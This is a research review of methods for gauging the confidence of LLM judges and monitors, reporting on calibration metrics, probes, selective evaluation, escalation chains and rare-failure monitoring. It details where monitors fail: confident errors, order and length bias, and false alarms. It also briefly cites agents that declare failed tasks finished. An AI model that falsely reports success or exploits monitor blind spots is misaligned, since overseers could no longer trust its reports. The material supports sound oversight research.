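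The three small models graded with similar accuracy (88% to 92%), but their confidence scores differed in usefulness. The AUROC of those scores was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini used only three different values in all 2,100 decisions, nearly always close to 100. When Burleigh simulated sending low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same family, the Claude pair escalated 7% of decisions and cost 76% less than using the large model throughout, with no statistically detectable loss of agreement with the experts. The Gemini pair did lose agreement, because with so few distinct values the operator had few thresholds to choose from.

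*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated votes in seven open models that graded students' science answers from three datasets. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.166, against 0.229 for votes and 0.235 for token probabilities. But 86% of the stated and token-based confidences together were above 0.8, although the graders were right only about 75% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept nearly every grade, so an operator has to set the threshold based on the values a particular judge produces.

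Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three methods, but it still wasn't good. On one set of short science answers, the four larger models had an average accuracy of 78% and an average Brier score of 0.183, where lower is better. Always stating 78% would have scored 0.170. A constant answer also scored better on the other two datasets. Of the seven models, only the best, GPT-OSS-120B, did better on any dataset than it would have by always stating its own average accuracy, and by no more than 0.005.

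Extra computation does not reliably make a judge's stated confidence more accurate. In *VERA*, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026) had a judge read three independent judgments before giving its verdict and confidence, with and without similar labelled examples. On human preferences from MT-Bench, the AUROC of stated confidence stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 in every set-up, including a single call.

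### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict and gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" 0.08 and "no" 0.20. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues add up the variants of each verdict, so a "yes" from this judge has a confidence of 0.78. P(True), the true-or-false check used by Kadavath and colleagues, also relies on a token probability. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) applies it to a model's full response, which requires a second call to the model but works for answers of any length.

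Many operators cannot see these probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic did not reveal them for any Claude model, and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

Even when the probabilities are available, they may be a poor measure of the judge's uncertainty. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source documents and return its analysis and verdict in a structured format. On three public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. This is probably because the judge had already written its analysis, which left only one plausible verdict. If so, the probability reflects how well the verdict fits the analysis, and it can be just as high when the analysis is wrong.

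In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Their AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49 on two benchmarks, and wrong verdicts had higher average log-probabilities in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark. An operator could reverse such a signal, but would need labelled verdicts to discover that it was backwards.

Token probabilities did better in other tests. On one of Indeed's own checks, those of the same GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.912, higher than either stated confidence or Qi and colleagues' method. For the larger models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, token probabilities discriminated slightly better than stated confidence on two of the three datasets, although they were less well calibrated. An operator who can see the probabilities therefore has reason to test them on a labelled sample before discarding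 them.

### Ten votes for the same mistake

An operator can measure agreement by running the judge several times with some randomness and taking the majority verdict. The share of votes for that verdict serves as the confidence, so seven votes out of ten give 0.7.

Suppose a judge has to grade the claim that 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 100 ends in 24 zeros. Each zero needs a factor of 2 and a factor of 5, and there are more than enough 2s, so the number of zeros equals the number of 5s. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) contain a second 5, which makes 24, so the claim is correct. A judge that always misses the second 5s will count 20 and reject the claim. It may word its reasoning differently each time, but it will reach the same count in all ten runs, so its agreement will be 1.0 even though its verdict is wrong.

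The share of votes a verdict receives estimates how often the judge would give that verdict again. This is a good guide to correctness when mistakes are random slips, since a slip in one run is unlikely to recur in the next. It fails when the judge has a misconception, because the judge repeats the resulting error as consistently as it repeats answers it knows. Suppose a judge is reliably right on 80 questions, reliably wrong on 10, and guessing on another 10. Repeated votes will expose the guesses, which contain about 5 errors. The other 10 errors are among the 90 unanimous verdicts, and more votes would not reveal them.

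Such errors appear to be common in the grading study. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues collected five votes per case, and 89.5% of the results were unanimous. About 25% of all verdicts were wrong, but only 10.6% of all verdicts came from split votes. Even if every split verdict was wrong, about one in six unanimous verdicts must have been wrong too. Agreement averaged 0.97, so most of the method's calibration error came from treating stability as correctness.

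The problem may persist in more capable models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, the errors they repeat across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent. Four common error-detection methods all had clear weaknesses in catching these errors. A probe that drew on a second model improved detection, which makes sense if the second model does not share the first one's misconception.

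### Swapping the answers

When a judge compares two answers, the operator can show them in both orders. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 30% when A comes second. The average is 60%, and the gap shows that position strongly influenced the verdict.

Swapping the order takes one extra call and often makes the verdicts themselves more accurate. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models as judges on eight benchmarks of human-labelled preferences. Averaging over both orders raised accuracy on seven of the eight.

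The exception was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time before averaging and 45.6% after. They tended to prefer longer answers, and their position bias had partly hidden this. Swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer, so a judge with a strong preference for length will choose the same answer both times, even when it is the worse one.

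Xu and colleagues found that a judge can often be consistent but wrong. One of their judges, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of the pairs in a preference benchmark called Auto-J. Its verdict was both consistent and correct on only 59% of the pairs, so about a third of its consistent verdicts were wrong. When they trained a larger judge further, the share of pairs it judged both consistently and correctly rose from 61% to 63%, while its consistency fell from 90% to 87%. An operator who measured only consistency would have thought the judge had got worse.

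### Looking for contradictions in the reasoning

Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, checks the analysis a judge has already written for signs that the verdict may be unreliable. The judge lists the claims in a text, checks each against a source document and then gives a verdict. VERDI measures what share of the reasoning steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings are, and how many of the judge's quotations appear in the source. It also counts the words, hedges (such as "partially"), negations and quotations in the analysis. A simple statistical model, fitted to labelled verdicts, combines these measurements into a confidence score.

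With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.72 on summaries of news articles, 0.74 on claims checked against Wikipedia and 0.91 on scientific claims. Token probabilities scored between 0.37 and 0.52 on the same benchmarks. VERDI also outperformed a method that samples five lines of reasoning, by a clear margin on the Wikipedia claims but only slightly on the summaries.

The idea behind VERDI is that a judge's reasoning often contradicts a wrong verdict, but one of the paper's own examples shows that a contradiction need not mean doubt. A judge checks three claims about a job applicant and finds support for two. The third, about leading a team, has no support in the résumé. The instructions require a verdict of "no" if even one claim is fabricated, so the verdict is clear. Yet two of the three findings seem to count against it, and VERDI assigns only moderate confidence. (The paper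 gives the share of agreeing steps as 2/3, though its definition appears to give 1/3.)

On Indeed's own data, the simple counts alone predicted the judge's errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the three measures of consistency and evidence. The two groups were about equal on the Wikipedia claims. Counts can predict errors for reasons that have little to do with doubt. For example, a judge that rejects a claim will probably write "not" more often, so if its rejections are less reliable than its approvals, the number of negations will help to predict its mistakes.

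The method's main weakness is that it misses errors backed by consistent reasoning. In 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes on the Wikipedia claims, at least four fifths of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict. The judge had typically misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from that misreading, like the judge that miscounts the zeros.

### Training a probe

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the case. To build a probe that estimates a judge's confidence, researchers run the judge on cases with known answers, save its activations, and train the probe to predict which verdicts were right. On a new case, the probe needs only the activations the judge already produces. But the operator needs access to the model's internals and may have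 to train a new probe whenever the judge changes.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to minimize the Brier score, then tested them on JudgeBench, which was not in the training data.

| Judge | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
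| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

For Llama 70B, the probe cut the calibration error almost in half but was no better at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. Lowering all of the judge's stated confidences might have had much the same effect. The probes were also too cautious on RewardBench, an easier benchmark on which stated confidence was usually better calibrated.

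VERA, a method from Xu and colleagues, computes a direction for each possible verdict without gradual training. It averages the activations from cases where that verdict was right and subtracts the average from cases where it was wrong, so the direction points from "wrong" towards "right". The score for a new case is the cosine of the angle between its activations and this direction.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the average for correct "A" verdicts is (3, 1) and the average for incorrect ones is (1, 1), the direction is the difference, (2, 0). A new "A" verdict with activations (4, 3) scores 8/(5 × 2), or 0.8, while one with activations (−3, 4) scores −0.6. The first verdict is more likely to be right, but turning the scores into probabilities takes another step and more labelled cases.

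Xu and colleagues compared VERA with the two simplest methods on a company's private auditing task and on human preferences from MT-Bench. The table gives each method's AUROC before and after fine-tuning the judges on labelled verdicts.

| Task | Judge | Fine-tuned? | Stated confidence | Token probability | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Qwen3-8B | No | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.812 |
| | | Yes | 0.497 | 0.857 | 0.867 |
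| Auditing | Qwen3-14B | No | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.831 |
| | | Yes | 0.747 | 0.866 | 0.869 |
| MT-Bench | Qwen3-8B | No | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.710 |
| | | Yes | 0.532 | 0.732 | 0.726 |
| MT-Bench | Qwen3-14B | No | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| | | Yes | 0.532 | 0.735 | 0.736 |

VERA was clearly the best method before fine-tuning, but afterwards token probabilities did about as well. One explanation is that VERA is partly a second judge. When only two verdicts are possible, a wrong "A" means the answer is "B", so a probe trained to detect wrong "A" verdicts is learning to recognize cases where the answer is "B". Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave nearly the same verdict on every auditing case and was right only 30% of the time, yet VERA could still separate the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones. VERA had learned a distinction from labelled examples that the judge's verdicts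 did not reflect. Fine-tuning trains the judge on similar labels, which may be why VERA lost most of its advantage.

### Does the judge know more than its verdict shows?

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes to predict the human preference itself. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, while a probe on the same judges' activations was right 84.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from a shortcut, since choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9% on this benchmark. After they removed the influence of length and eight other superficial features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The activations evidently contain useful information that does not affect the verdict, though Mukherjee and Sitaram note that they have not shown that the judge uses it.

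They also tested whether a simpler version of the probe gives better confidence estimates. Their baseline was the *verdict margin*, or how strongly the judge's output favours one answer over the other. Their measure amounts to average accuracy as an operator goes from keeping every verdict to keeping only the most confident ones. If confidence is useful, this average should be higher than the accuracy on all cases.

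| Benchmark | Judge's accuracy, all cases | Average when selecting by verdict margin | Probe's accuracy, all cases | Average when selecting by probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.456 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.822 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.684 | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.921 |
| MT-Bench | 0.697 | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.823 |
| JudgeBench | 0.545 | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.555 |

On LLMBar, the judges were more often wrong when their margin was large, so selecting by margin lowered accuracy. On MT-Bench, selecting by margin and selecting by the probe's confidence each raised accuracy by about 8 points. The probe's final accuracy was higher mostly because its verdicts were more accurate before selection.

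JudgeBench is the most worrying case for oversight because it tests correctness instead of preference. The judges did little better than chance on it, and neither signal helped much in identifying which verdicts to trust.

### A close case or an unfamiliar one?

Suppose a judge compares two essays of almost equal quality, then two proofs in a branch of mathematics it does not understand. It might honestly report a confidence close to 0.5 both times. A stronger judge would probably find the essays just as hard to separate, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But one of the proofs may be plainly wrong, and a specialist could tell which. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the essays *aleatoric*, because it comes from the case itself, and the uncertainty about the proofs *epistemic*, because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

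Burleigh's data offer the best evidence on close cases. The three experts disagreed on about 10% of the decisions. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.83 on those and 0.91 on the rest, and it was also lower where the experts had taken longer to decide. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. Burleigh warns that something simpler than ambiguity, such as the length of the conversation, might both slow people down and lower a model's confidence.

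Haiku's confidence also had an AUROC of 0.876 on the decisions where all three experts agreed, so it helped identify errors on cases that people didn't find close. But if confidence falls both when a case is ambiguous and when the judge lacks the competence to decide it, an operator who sees 0.8 can't tell which is the reason.

None of these studies tests whether any signal can separate the two. A direct test would need some cases that experts find clear but the judge cannot evaluate, and others that the judge understands but experts find close. Repeated votes seem unlikely to separate them, since a judge may waver on both kinds or keep giving the same wrong verdict on the unfamiliar ones. Radharapu and colleagues' probes were fairly well calibrated on the difficult JudgeBench but too cautious on the easier RewardBench. They may have given moderate confidence on both, so the JudgeBench result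 does not establish that they detected unfamiliar material.

Asking the judge for a reason would be more direct. Qi and colleagues instructed the judge to label claims it could not check separately from fabricated ones, but they did not test whether it did so correctly. A judge may also fail to express doubt when it has the option. In Xu and colleagues' tests of single judges and panels on MT-Bench, the judges could call a comparison a tie. They did not abstain on any of the 6,710 comparisons in any of the six set-ups, although 36% to 40% of their verdicts were wrong.

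## How can a judge decline a case, and what does declining guarantee?

Permission to decline is often not enough, because the judge may never use it, as happened in Xu and colleagues' tests. Most systems therefore use a fixed rule, which researchers call *selective evaluation*. The judge always gives a verdict and a confidence, and the operator discards the verdict if the confidence is below a threshold. The operator has to choose the threshold and would like to know how far to trust the verdicts that pass it.

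### The price of an error

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when to decline a case in 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $50, and passing the case to a reviewer who is always right costs $5. Keeping the case has an expected cost of $50 times the chance of an error, so the judge should keep only the cases it is more than 90% likely to get right. In general, the judge should give a verdict only when the chance of an error is below *d*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong verdict.

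The made-up judge gave 1,000 verdicts. It was wrong on 5% of the 600 it gave with 0.95 confidence, 24% of the 250 at 0.80, and 47% of the 150 at 0.60. The table shows the downsides of each policy.

| Cases escalated | Errors left | Total cost if *d* = 0.1 | Total cost if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Confidence 0.60 | 90 | 105 | 135 |
| Confidence 0.60 and 0.80 | 30 | 70 | 150 |
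| All | 0 | 100 | 300 |

Chow's rule sends both lower bands to the reviewer when the penalty for a review is 0.1, but only the lowest band when the penalty is 0.3.

The rule needs calibrated confidence because it compares the judge's estimated chance of error with *d*, the penalty for escalating. If *d* is 0.22, a confidence of 0.80 implies a 20% chance of error, so the judge decides the cases in the middle band itself. The real error rate there is 24%, so escalating them would have given a slightly lower total penalty (118 against 123). The difference is small because this judge is only slightly overconfident. A judge that is about 89% confident but right half the time, as GPT-4o seems to have been on JudgeBench, would fail to escalate most of the cases it gets wrong.

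Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong on a share *r* of the cases it receives, the expected loss from escalating is *d* + *r*, where *d* is the loss assigned to the review itself. With *d* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.15, the middle band is no longer worth escalating, because the expected loss is 0.25 with escalation and 0.24 without it.

Operators rarely know how much harm an error would do, so most methods have them set a maximum error rate instead. The method then tries to keep as many verdicts as possible without exceeding that rate.

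### From a labelled sample to a guarantee

Suppose the operator will tolerate errors in up to 11% of accepted verdicts. In the labelled sample, accepting the top two bands gives 90 errors in 850 verdicts, or 10.6%. The true error rate could still be above 11%, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance.

A safer method is to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound used here is the highest rate that would still have at least a 10% chance of producing as few errors as were observed. For 90 errors in 850 verdicts, it is about 12%, so the two bands together fail. For the top band alone, with 30 errors in 600, it is about 6.3%, so the operator accepts only that band. Small samples need a wide margin, so to show by this standard that the error rate is below 10%, an operator needs 22 accepted verdicts with no errors, or 38 with one.

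An operator who tries a hundred thresholds and picks any that passes will sometimes pick one that passed by luck. *Fixed-sequence testing* limits this risk. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step in an order chosen beforehand, and stops at the first failure. The operator can end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first too-loose threshold in the sequence passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

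The guarantee is that at least 90% of labelled samples will lead to a threshold that meets the target. A threshold meets the target if the error rate among accepted verdicts is low enough on average over new cases from the same source as the labelled ones.

The guarantee does not cover any single case, or even any single kind of case. Suppose a judge rules on 900 chat answers and gets 54 wrong, then rules on 100 mathematical proofs and gets 46 wrong. Its overall error rate meets a 10% target, but its verdicts on proofs are little better than coin flips. An operator who cares about proofs has to calibrate on proofs separately.

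### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this kind of test to a chain of judges. The judges compared pairs of answers, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the preference of most human annotators.

The researchers estimated the judge's confidence using *simulated annotators*. They showed the judge five examples of one person's preferences and had it predict that person's choice on a new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other people and averaged the five sets of probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 50% and confidence is low. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chat answers, this method cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 compared with ordinary token probabilities.

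Most of the benefit on this dataset seems to come from averaging over several different prompts, rather than from imitating different people as the method's name suggests. In a control where Jung and colleagues assigned the example preferences at random, the ECE was still only 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.705.

Jung and colleagues then set a threshold for each judge on 500 labelled pairs. Mistral-7B, the cheapest judge, received every pair. GPT-3.5-turbo received the pairs Mistral declined, and GPT-4-turbo received those both had declined. They calibrated each judge only on the pairs that reached it, because declined pairs are harder than average.

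Each of the three judges has its own threshold, and any of the three could be set too loosely. To keep the total risk of this at or below 10%, the researchers allowed each judge a third of it, because the chance that at least one threshold is too loose is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If all three judges meet the target error rate, the whole chain does too, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs.

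The method was tested on summaries of online posts. The target was 90% agreement with people, and the test was repeated over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accept if confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chain of three judges with the threshold test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

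The first row shows the danger of trusting a judge's confidence without checking it. The second row has almost the same coverage as the chain but misses the target about half the time, which is expected when a threshold only just passes on its own calibration data.

The chain can cost more than using GPT-4-turbo alone. On chat answers, with an 85% target, it used GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of its verdicts, but running five simulated annotators per judge made it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one simulated annotator per judge, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4-turbo, and its coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

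The guarantee is also about agreement with people, which is weaker than correctness when people can't evaluate the answers. Human annotators agreed with one another less on the pairs the chain declined (82%) than on those it accepted (90%). That is sensible for a judge of preferences, but it doesn't show that the chain would decline a technical question that most people get wrong in the same way.

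### More verdicts for a weaker promise

Strict tests discard many good verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more of them by giving a weaker guarantee. To measure confidence, it averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers.

They set the threshold by scoring the verdicts it accepts from the labelled sample. For a target error rate of 10%, each correct verdict adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the operator uses the loosest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1. This is the same as adding one to the number of errors and requiring the resulting error rate to be at most 10%. Out of 100 accepted verdicts, this rule allows 9 errors, while the test that Jung and colleagues use would allow a single judge only 5.

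*SCOPE* meets the 10% error target on average over both new cases and possible calibration samples, but an operator usually calibrates only once and may draw an unlucky sample. In the experiments, the average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual splits were probably over 10%. An operator who needs the threshold from that one calibration to be safe should use the stricter test.

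Both guarantees hold for a judge of any quality, because a poor judge can meet the target error rate by declining almost everything. On MT-Bench with a 10% target, Qwen2.5-7B gave verdicts on 25% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B on 54%. With a 5% target, coverage (the share of pairs given a verdict) fell to 2% and 7%. A guaranteed error rate of 5% therefore means little unless the judge's coverage is also reported.

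These experiments also give more reason to doubt simulated annotators. With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, simulated annotators had an AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.658 for ordinary token probabilities and 0.685 for judging in both orders.

So far, a judge that declines has passed the case on. A later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), lets the judge look for missing knowledge first. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, using only what it learned in training. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 20% error target, about 45% of trivia questions needed no search. The paper reports substantially higher coverage than either never searching or always searching.

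For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the calculated upper bound on the error rate holds with the chosen confidence, such as 95%. But the method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage, and the basic guarantee does not account for that search. The researchers also offer a stricter version that divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound among all the pairs. With 500 possible values for each threshold, there are 250,000 pairs, so this version would need 147 accepted verdicts without an error to show an error rate below 10%, compared with 29 for a single pair.

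The guarantee also depends on the correctness labels. Badshah and colleagues labeled answers in three ways, one of which was to ask a 7-billion-parameter model that could see the reference answer. With that model's labels, the guarantee limits the judge's disagreement with the model, including on cases the model gets wrong.

### A cheap judge in front of an expensive one

Jev, the most cautious of the decision models in Demir's legal test, is a commercial service from the company TypeSafe. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University compared Jev with 16 other judges and used its confidence to decide when to call GPT-6 Astra. TypeSafe does not disclose how it trained Jev, so the researchers could not rule out that its training data included some of the test questions.

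Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. The table gives their accuracy.

| Task | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers checked against supplied evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Difficult questions of correctness (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Pairs in which the worse answer is written more elaborately (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

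Jev kept up with GPT-6 when the answer was evident from the text, but did worse when the judge had to work something out. On logic puzzles, Jev was right 68% of the time and GPT-6 96%. One of the researchers reviewed the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed, without seeing their verdicts or the benchmark's labels, and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

Jev was less confident on most of the items where it did worse than GPT-6. Across the first three tasks, Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 items, and on those the two judges were almost equally accurate (94.7% for Jev and 94.4% for GPT-6). On the rest, GPT-6 was 75% accurate and Jev was 68% accurate.

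Li and colleagues limit how much accuracy the combined system may lose compared with using GPT-6 for everything, rather than setting a maximum error rate. On each labelled pair, the system scores 1 if it is right and GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The first version of the rule picks the loosest threshold with an average score of at least −0.02, meaning a loss of at most two percentage points. A stricter version subtracts a margin for sample size from the average before comparing it with −0.02.

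The margin is important because, in simulated calibrations on the two preference benchmarks, the first version lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. With 96 labels, the stricter version cut this to about 5%, and separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut it to 0.6%. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-6, the first version set a threshold of 0.7, which worked on RewardBench but lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 calibration pairs came from JudgeBench, so the threshold mostly reflected the easier RewardBench pairs.

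The first two rows of the next table show a threshold of 0.9, set using the first version. The last two rows show a live test on new workloads, for which the researchers wrote down the procedure before calling any model. They used the stricter version with 100 labelled pairs for each workload. Each pair in PPE contains one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in a subject such as mathematics, science or coding.

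| Pairs | Escalated | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE, new (400) | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench with answers from Claude, new (170) | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

On the two new workloads together, the system escalated 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. The exact tie is partly luck, since the data are compatible with a true difference of 0.7 points in either direction. The system saved only a quarter of the cost, because Jev was weak on these questions and could safely decide few of them itself. Declining ought to work this way, with the operator paying more instead of getting worse verdicts when the first judge is weak on the questions.

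The method depends on Jev being unsure when it is wrong. On preference pairs, Jev had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% of its errors on JudgeBench. For GPT-6, the shares were 41% and 25%. GPT-6 made far fewer errors on JudgeBench, so its confident verdicts there were still more reliable than Jev's (2.0% wrong, compared with 6.5%). Nobody checks GPT-6's verdicts in this system. If an operator had a person review the ones below the same 0.9 threshold, that review would not catch 41% of GPT-6's mistakes on RewardBench or 25% on JudgeBench.

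Jev's confidence was less useful when the worse answer was the more polished one. Its AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.76 on such pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs written in the same style. Its confidence was useless for detecting invented information without a reference text. Li and colleagues gave this task to Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, using 200 general responses, half of which contained invented information. The judges were right 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, which is no better than chance, so no confidence threshold could have reliably separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Sending the cases to either of the other two judges would not have helped either.

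### When failures are rare

A guaranteed overall error rate is nearly useless for a monitor. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that approves everything has an error rate of 0.1% and full coverage, so it would pass any of the tests above. The operator needs a limit on the share of *harmful* actions that the monitor misses. Estimating that share requires labelled harmful actions, and a random sample of 500 actions would contain only 0.5 harmful actions on average.

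False alarms are the other difficulty, because they easily outnumber true alerts when failures are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations in papers. When 2% of citations are fabricated, the best tools flag 6 to 10 citations for each fabricated one they catch, and the most aggressive flag more than 35.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this in practice at MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use. Its monitors check after the fact for problems such as unsafe advice to students, false claims or answers that break off. Over six months, they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second model reviewed each flag and could not confirm 94% of them. Once, after a supplier updated a judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not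 changed.

The team rewrote the instructions so that monitors would report only clear and serious failures, chose a model for each of the 21 monitors, and ran many of them up to five times on the same case. A case went to the main review queue only if every run flagged it. If only some runs flagged it, the case went to a separate, lower-priority record, which was a mild form of declining.

On 2,482 invented test cases, the old monitors raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. The new monitors raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were correct. To check that the new monitors could still detect failures, the team wrote 570 unmistakable examples, and the monitors caught all of them.

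The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the monitors on the same cases they used to report results, and they checked the old flags partly with automatic rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The perfect score on unmistakable failures is weak evidence of how well the monitors catch subtle ones. Some monitors were also tested on very few examples, and a monitor that catches 12 out of 12 failures could still miss a quarter of them in a larger sample.

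Requiring unanimity also means missing more failures. If a monitor notices a failure 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all flag it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the extra misses in a tool that helps them improve their products, but say they would be wrong to accept them in one that has to block harmful messages as they appear.

Simple classifiers can be better than language models at choosing which cases humans should review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that declare a task finished when it has failed. For the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best model judge, though they had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same settings.

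How accurate the monitor's scores need to be depends on how cases are selected for review. If a reviewer takes the 50 highest scores each day, the monitor only has to rank cases well. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that tests monitors for coding agents, gives an example in which every score above 8 triggers a review. The scores themselves then have to be accurate, because a monitor whose scores drift upwards will send the reviewer too many cases even if it still ranks them well.

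### The end of the chain

Escalation helps only if the next judge is right where the last one was wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this for Jev on tasks where people had rated essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. They checked how three language models had judged the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on rating scales. The models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Escalating these cases would have cost more and corrected almost none of them. Even when thresholds were chosen using the correct answers, no chain of Jev and one of the three models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

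Some of these errors may really be disagreements with the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. By contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Escalation works well when the second judge can do something the first can't, such as solve the problem, and badly when both read the same text in the same way.

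Human reviewers may have information that models lack, but they have little time. MagicSchool's old monitors raised about 770 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have kept eight people busy full time, mostly with false alarms. When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to give them the cases where they will fix the most errors. In the 1,000-verdict example, the first 150 reviews remove 70 errors, the next 250 remove 60, and the last 600 remove only 30.

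Somebody also has to take the cases a judge declines. In Jung and colleagues' test on summaries, the chain left 44% of the pairs without a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* labels its declined cases "human review", but no human reviewed them in the experiments. That is reasonable in a study of accepted verdicts, but an operator still has to decide what to do with the rest. If the most capable reviewer available can't evaluate a case either, passing it up the chain only adds delay. In training, the operator can leave the answer out of the reward. When an agent is waiting for permission to act, the operator has to block the action or allow it unevaluated.

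## How can a model be trained to report its limits truthfully?

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else teaches a model to guess, because "I don't know" never earns anything. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that guessing scores better than abstaining however unsure the model is, as long as some answer has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks responses out of 10, and the rubric may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

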